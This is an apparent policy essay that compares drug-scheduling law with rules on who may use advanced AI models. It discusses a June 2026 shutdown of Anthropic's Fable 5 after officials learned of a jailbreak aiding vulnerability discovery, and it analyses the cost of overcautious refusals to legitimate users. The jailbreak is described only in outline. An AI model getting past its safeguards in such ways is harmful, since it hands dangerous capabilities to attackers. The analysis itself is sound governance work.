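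They would also create a schedule for *managed market access*. People could buy a drug such as marijuana without a prescription, but only from registered sellers. To stay registered, a seller might have to stop advertising to minors, offer no free samples or loyalty rewards, keep the product below a set strength and disclose its lobbying. States could still ban the drug. For drugs as dangerous as heroin, a separate schedule would allow supervised use at non-profit or government sites. Companies would have a reason to restrain themselves, because officials could move a drug to the stricter schedule if its sales did enough harm.

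Some evidence supports controls on sellers. Lawrence and Pozen cite research finding that the 1998 settlement with tobacco companies, which restricted their marketing and lobbying, contributed to a significant fall in smoking.

Managed market access for AI would shift part of the burden from buyers to sellers. Customers would have less to prove, but a company that advertised a risky tool to teenagers could lose the right to sell it. This approach would suit image-editing tools better than tools that write exploits, since a company could obey every marketing rule and still sell an exploit to a ransomware gang.

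In a published reply, Gillespie and Oliva, in *Institutional Design, Drug Policy, and the Limits of Abstraction*, accept much of this diagnosis but doubt the remedy. They think Lawrence and Pozen underrate the FDA, which already weighs benefits against harms and considers evidence from outside clinical trials. They are also wary of adding schedules to a system whose criteria they consider irrational. (They cite a handbook from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that calls the system "irrational and unscientific".)

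The DEA treats diversion from legal channels and use without medical advice as signs that a drug has potential for abuse. But strict scheduling makes the drug harder to get legally, which pushes more people into both and so produces evidence for keeping the controls. An AI company could make the same mistake if it treated every attempt to get round a block as a sign of bad intent, because an honest tester who meets a needless refusal will also try rewording the request.

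Gillespie and Oliva also doubt that the DEA would carry out the reform. Lawrence and Pozen cite as a precedent the special registration for prescribing controlled drugs remotely. Congress ordered it in 2008 and again in 2018, but the DEA didn't propose a rule until January 2025, and the registration still doesn't exist in practice. This delay is a good reason not to leave a new access route to an agency that doesn't want it.

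### How the DEA took over scientific judgments

Early drafts of the Controlled Substances Act gave the attorney general sole power to schedule drugs. After scientists and doctors objected, Congress tried to keep scientific decisions away from law enforcement by making the health secretary's scientific and medical recommendations binding.

Marks (2025), in *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers*, argues that the health department can limit how strict a schedule the DEA chooses, in addition to its accepted power to keep a drug off the schedules. Courts and agencies dispute this second power. In April 2024 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel decided that the health department's recommendations bind the DEA only until formal rulemaking starts, after which the DEA owes them "significant deference".

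The Regulatory Review's *Who Is Really in Charge of Drug Scheduling?* (2026) describes this as a victory for the DEA. The victory was incomplete, because the same legal opinion found the DEA's test for accepted medical use "impermissibly narrow".

The health department also gave up some of its power by not using it. According to Marks, it has often adopted the DEA's scientific findings instead of checking them, while courts have deferred to the DEA's reading of the law. The DEA put MDMA (ecstasy) in Schedule I over the objections of researchers and health professionals. But in 2018 the health department opposed the DEA's plan to schedule kratom, a herbal supplement, and won.

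A law that gives AI decisions to both a scientific body and a security agency could have the same result. If the security agency has more staff and does all the enforcement, the scientists may end up approving its conclusions.

### The research trap in Schedule I

Schedule I drugs are legal only in approved research. To leave the schedule, a drug ordinarily needs an accepted medical use, and the DEA has traditionally looked for proof of this from controlled clinical trials. Mikos (2024) calls this test tyrannical because such proof is "almost impossible to generate", especially for a drug already in Schedule I. In a case about MDMA, a federal appeals court held that the DEA does not have to consider how scheduling would affect research.

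Mikos would let the DEA put a drug in a lower schedule even if it has no accepted medical use. Kreit (2026) argues that overlooked evidence from the history of the drug laws undermines the DEA's definition of medical use. Marijuana's reclassification may not help other drugs much. Mikos thinks the barriers remain for psychedelics such as psilocybin and LSD, according to Vanderbilt Law School's summary of his view.

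AI restrictions can create a similar trap. An outside researcher who thinks a safeguard blocks too much, or too little, needs access to the restricted model to prove it. A company that grants access only to people with a record of relevant work shuts out newcomers who could build that record only by using the model. Both problems are less severe than in drug research, because older and open-weight models allow some of the same experiments.

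### The restrictions of June 2026

For a few weeks in June 2026, the US government decided who could use some of the most advanced AI models. This began on 2 June, when President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary testing of such models for security risks. He had postponed a similar order less than two weeks earlier because he feared it would weaken America's technological lead (PBS, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, 2026).

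Under the order, a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models the scheme covered, and officials had until 1 August to design it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). Roll Call (2026) reports that developers could also work with agencies to "select trusted partners" for early access.

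Austin and Barsky (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, saw Trump's executive order on AI oversight as a notable shift for an administration that had favoured a nearly hands-off approach. But the order expressly created no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*).

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fable 5 had launched publicly three days earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

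The directive left Americans free to use the models, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026). But Anthropic switched both off for everybody that night. It reportedly couldn't check users' nationalities reliably in real time, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Most Fable 5 users had presumably never shown a passport. Older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

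The directive gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Malay Mail's *US bans foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards (a *jailbreak*) that helped with tasks such as finding software flaws. It called the jailbreak narrow and said it hadn't received detailed written support for the government's position.

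Officials had worried about these abilities since Anthropic warned about Mythos in the spring. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, said Amodei had basically told Washington in April that Mythos was a cyber weapon.

On 26 June OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would go only to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI did not name the roughly 20 customers. It limited the release at the administration's request, although it said Sol did not cross its own risk threshold. Hours later Anthropic said the government had allowed Mythos 5 to return for "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". Fable 5 stayed offline, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

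The less restricted model, which was supplied only to a few known organisations, came back first. That order is consistent with the case for delivery controls, because a jailbreak matters much more in a model that anybody can use, though the officials may have had other reasons.

The restrictions were temporary. OpenAI had said it expected broader availability "in the coming weeks". By October Fable was again Anthropic's public model, and vetted customers could apply for Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which is much better at hacking than Sol, under its own access rules.

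### Objections to the restrictions

Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former security chief at Facebook, said that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the action against Fable 5. Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, had analyzed research on the model. Stamos reviewed that analysis and found no risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't already present. He said that if the administration wanted to beat China, this was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do", according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

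Stamos had seen more technical evidence than most critics, but he works for an AI security company, and Amazon has a commercial interest in Anthropic's models. The government may also have had intelligence that he hadn't seen. Because the government didn't publish its evidence, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was right.

Anthropic thought there had been a "misunderstanding". It said applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments", according to LBC. That is plausible, since testers still find ways past even the strongest safeguards. If any jailbreak justified withdrawal, few models would stay on sale, so officials would need to say how much dangerous help a jailbreak must unlock before a model is withdrawn.

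Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected to the lack of procedure: "No law. No process. No oversight." Anthropic wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts". OpenAI went along with government approval of customers but didn't want it to become the long-term default.

Anthropic was also suing the government in a separate dispute. The Pentagon had designated the company a national security risk after Anthropic raised ethical and safety concerns about the use of AI in war. An agency that decides in private about a company its government is fighting in court can't easily prove that it was fair, though the dispute doesn't show that the June directive was retaliation.

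### The cost to legitimate users

The June shutdown cut off every Fable 5 user for at least two weeks. Ordinary access rules restrict users less at any one time, but they apply all year.

One cost is waiting, and a testing firm that works for clients has to wait for two approvals. Suppose a restricted model is useful for *T* months before an open model matches it. If a company refuses a share *r* of honest applicants and takes *d* months to approve the others, those applicants together lose this share of the model's value:

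*r* + (1 − *r*) × *d*/*T*

With a 10 per cent refusal rate, a two-week wait and a six-month lead, honest users lose about 17.5 per cent, more than two-fifths of it from waiting. A two-month wait would raise the loss to 40 per cent. So when open models are only a few months behind, faster decisions can help these users as much as more accurate ones.

When safeguards affect legitimate users in biology, the result is often a weaker answer. If Fable 5's safeguards sent a vaccine researcher's request to the older Opus 4.8, the researcher would still get help, but not from the best model. The difference would matter most on the hardest questions.

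Some people can't apply at all. An independent researcher, however skilled, can't get past Anthropic's Defense Access. Foreign researchers' access is also less certain. If Anthropic had been able to apply the June directive as written, a Canadian vaccine researcher in Boston would have lost Fable 5, while an American criminal could have kept using it. Nationality may matter when the threat is a foreign government, but it poorly predicts who will commit fraud or extortion.

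Approved users usually give up some privacy, because Anthropic retains their data. A hospital's data may describe security flaws it hasn't fixed. A testing firm that has promised its clients strict confidentiality would have to get their consent or do without the model.

Access decisions also affect competition. A security firm with the best model can work faster than a rival without it, and may win the rival's clients even if its own staff are no better. Anthropic sells a code-scanning service, Claude Security, so some firms that ask it for access may be its competitors. When the government approved about 20 customers for GPT-5.6 Sol, other firms couldn't find out which of their competitors had access.

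A regulator could measure some of what legitimate users lose by making companies publish their refusal rates, waiting times and the share of rejected applicants who succeed later. It would be harder to count the people who never apply because the forms, security requirements or loss of privacy put them off.

### Company, agency or independent body

The table compares three options for who decides on access. It assumes that an independent body would have its own funding and a legal right to see companies' records, neither of which is easy to arrange.

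| | AI company | Government agency | Independent body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Knows its models and can see how customers use them | Has intelligence about attackers, but relies on companies to explain their models | Can hire specialists, but needs access to models and records |
| Incentives | Earns money from approvals and fears a public scandal | Gets more blame for an attack than for lost research, and may favour or punish particular firms | Has less to gain from sales, but may hire from the industry or hope to work in it |
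| Appeal | Usually another application to the same company | Hearings and courts, where the law provides for them | Could review decisions by companies or agencies |
| Accountability | Answers to owners, customers and the general law | Answers to elected officials and courts, if it gives reasons they can check | Answers to those who appoint it, with a weaker link to voters |

A company is the obvious choice for routine decisions because it can act quickly and watch what happens afterwards, but it also benefits from the sale. A government agency doesn't earn money from approvals, but it may become too cautious. Lawrence and Pozen argue that the DEA has a budgetary reason to keep criminal controls, since enforcing them is its main work. An agency that runs an AI approval list could similarly come to depend on having many things to restrict.

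An independent body has weaknesses too. Lawrence and Pozen point to people who move between the FDA and drug companies, and they doubt that insulated experts can settle disputes about values. Those doubts matter less if the body only reviews cases. A reviewer can determine whether a tester's certificate is genuine, which is a question of fact, without deciding how much risk society should accept.

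Dividing the work therefore looks better than giving it all to one group. Elected officials could set the general rules after a public debate, companies could apply them to each customer, and an independent body could hear complaints. The history of drug scheduling suggests that this body would need its own staff and the power to overrule a company, or it could end up just approving the company's decisions.

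### What a rejected applicant can do now

A firm that Anthropic turns down for Red Team Access can reapply, which helps if the firm left out a document. Reapplying helps less if Anthropic misjudged the firm or dislikes the legal environment where the firm works, because Anthropic also decides the second application.

Drug law gives people stronger formal rights. Any interested party can petition the government to reclassify a drug, and a federal appeals court can review the result. But such a petition takes about nine years, and an AI model would be long out of date by then. To be useful to a security tester who was refused access, an appeal would need to provide a written reason for the refusal, a reviewer who hadn't made the first decision, and an answer within days.
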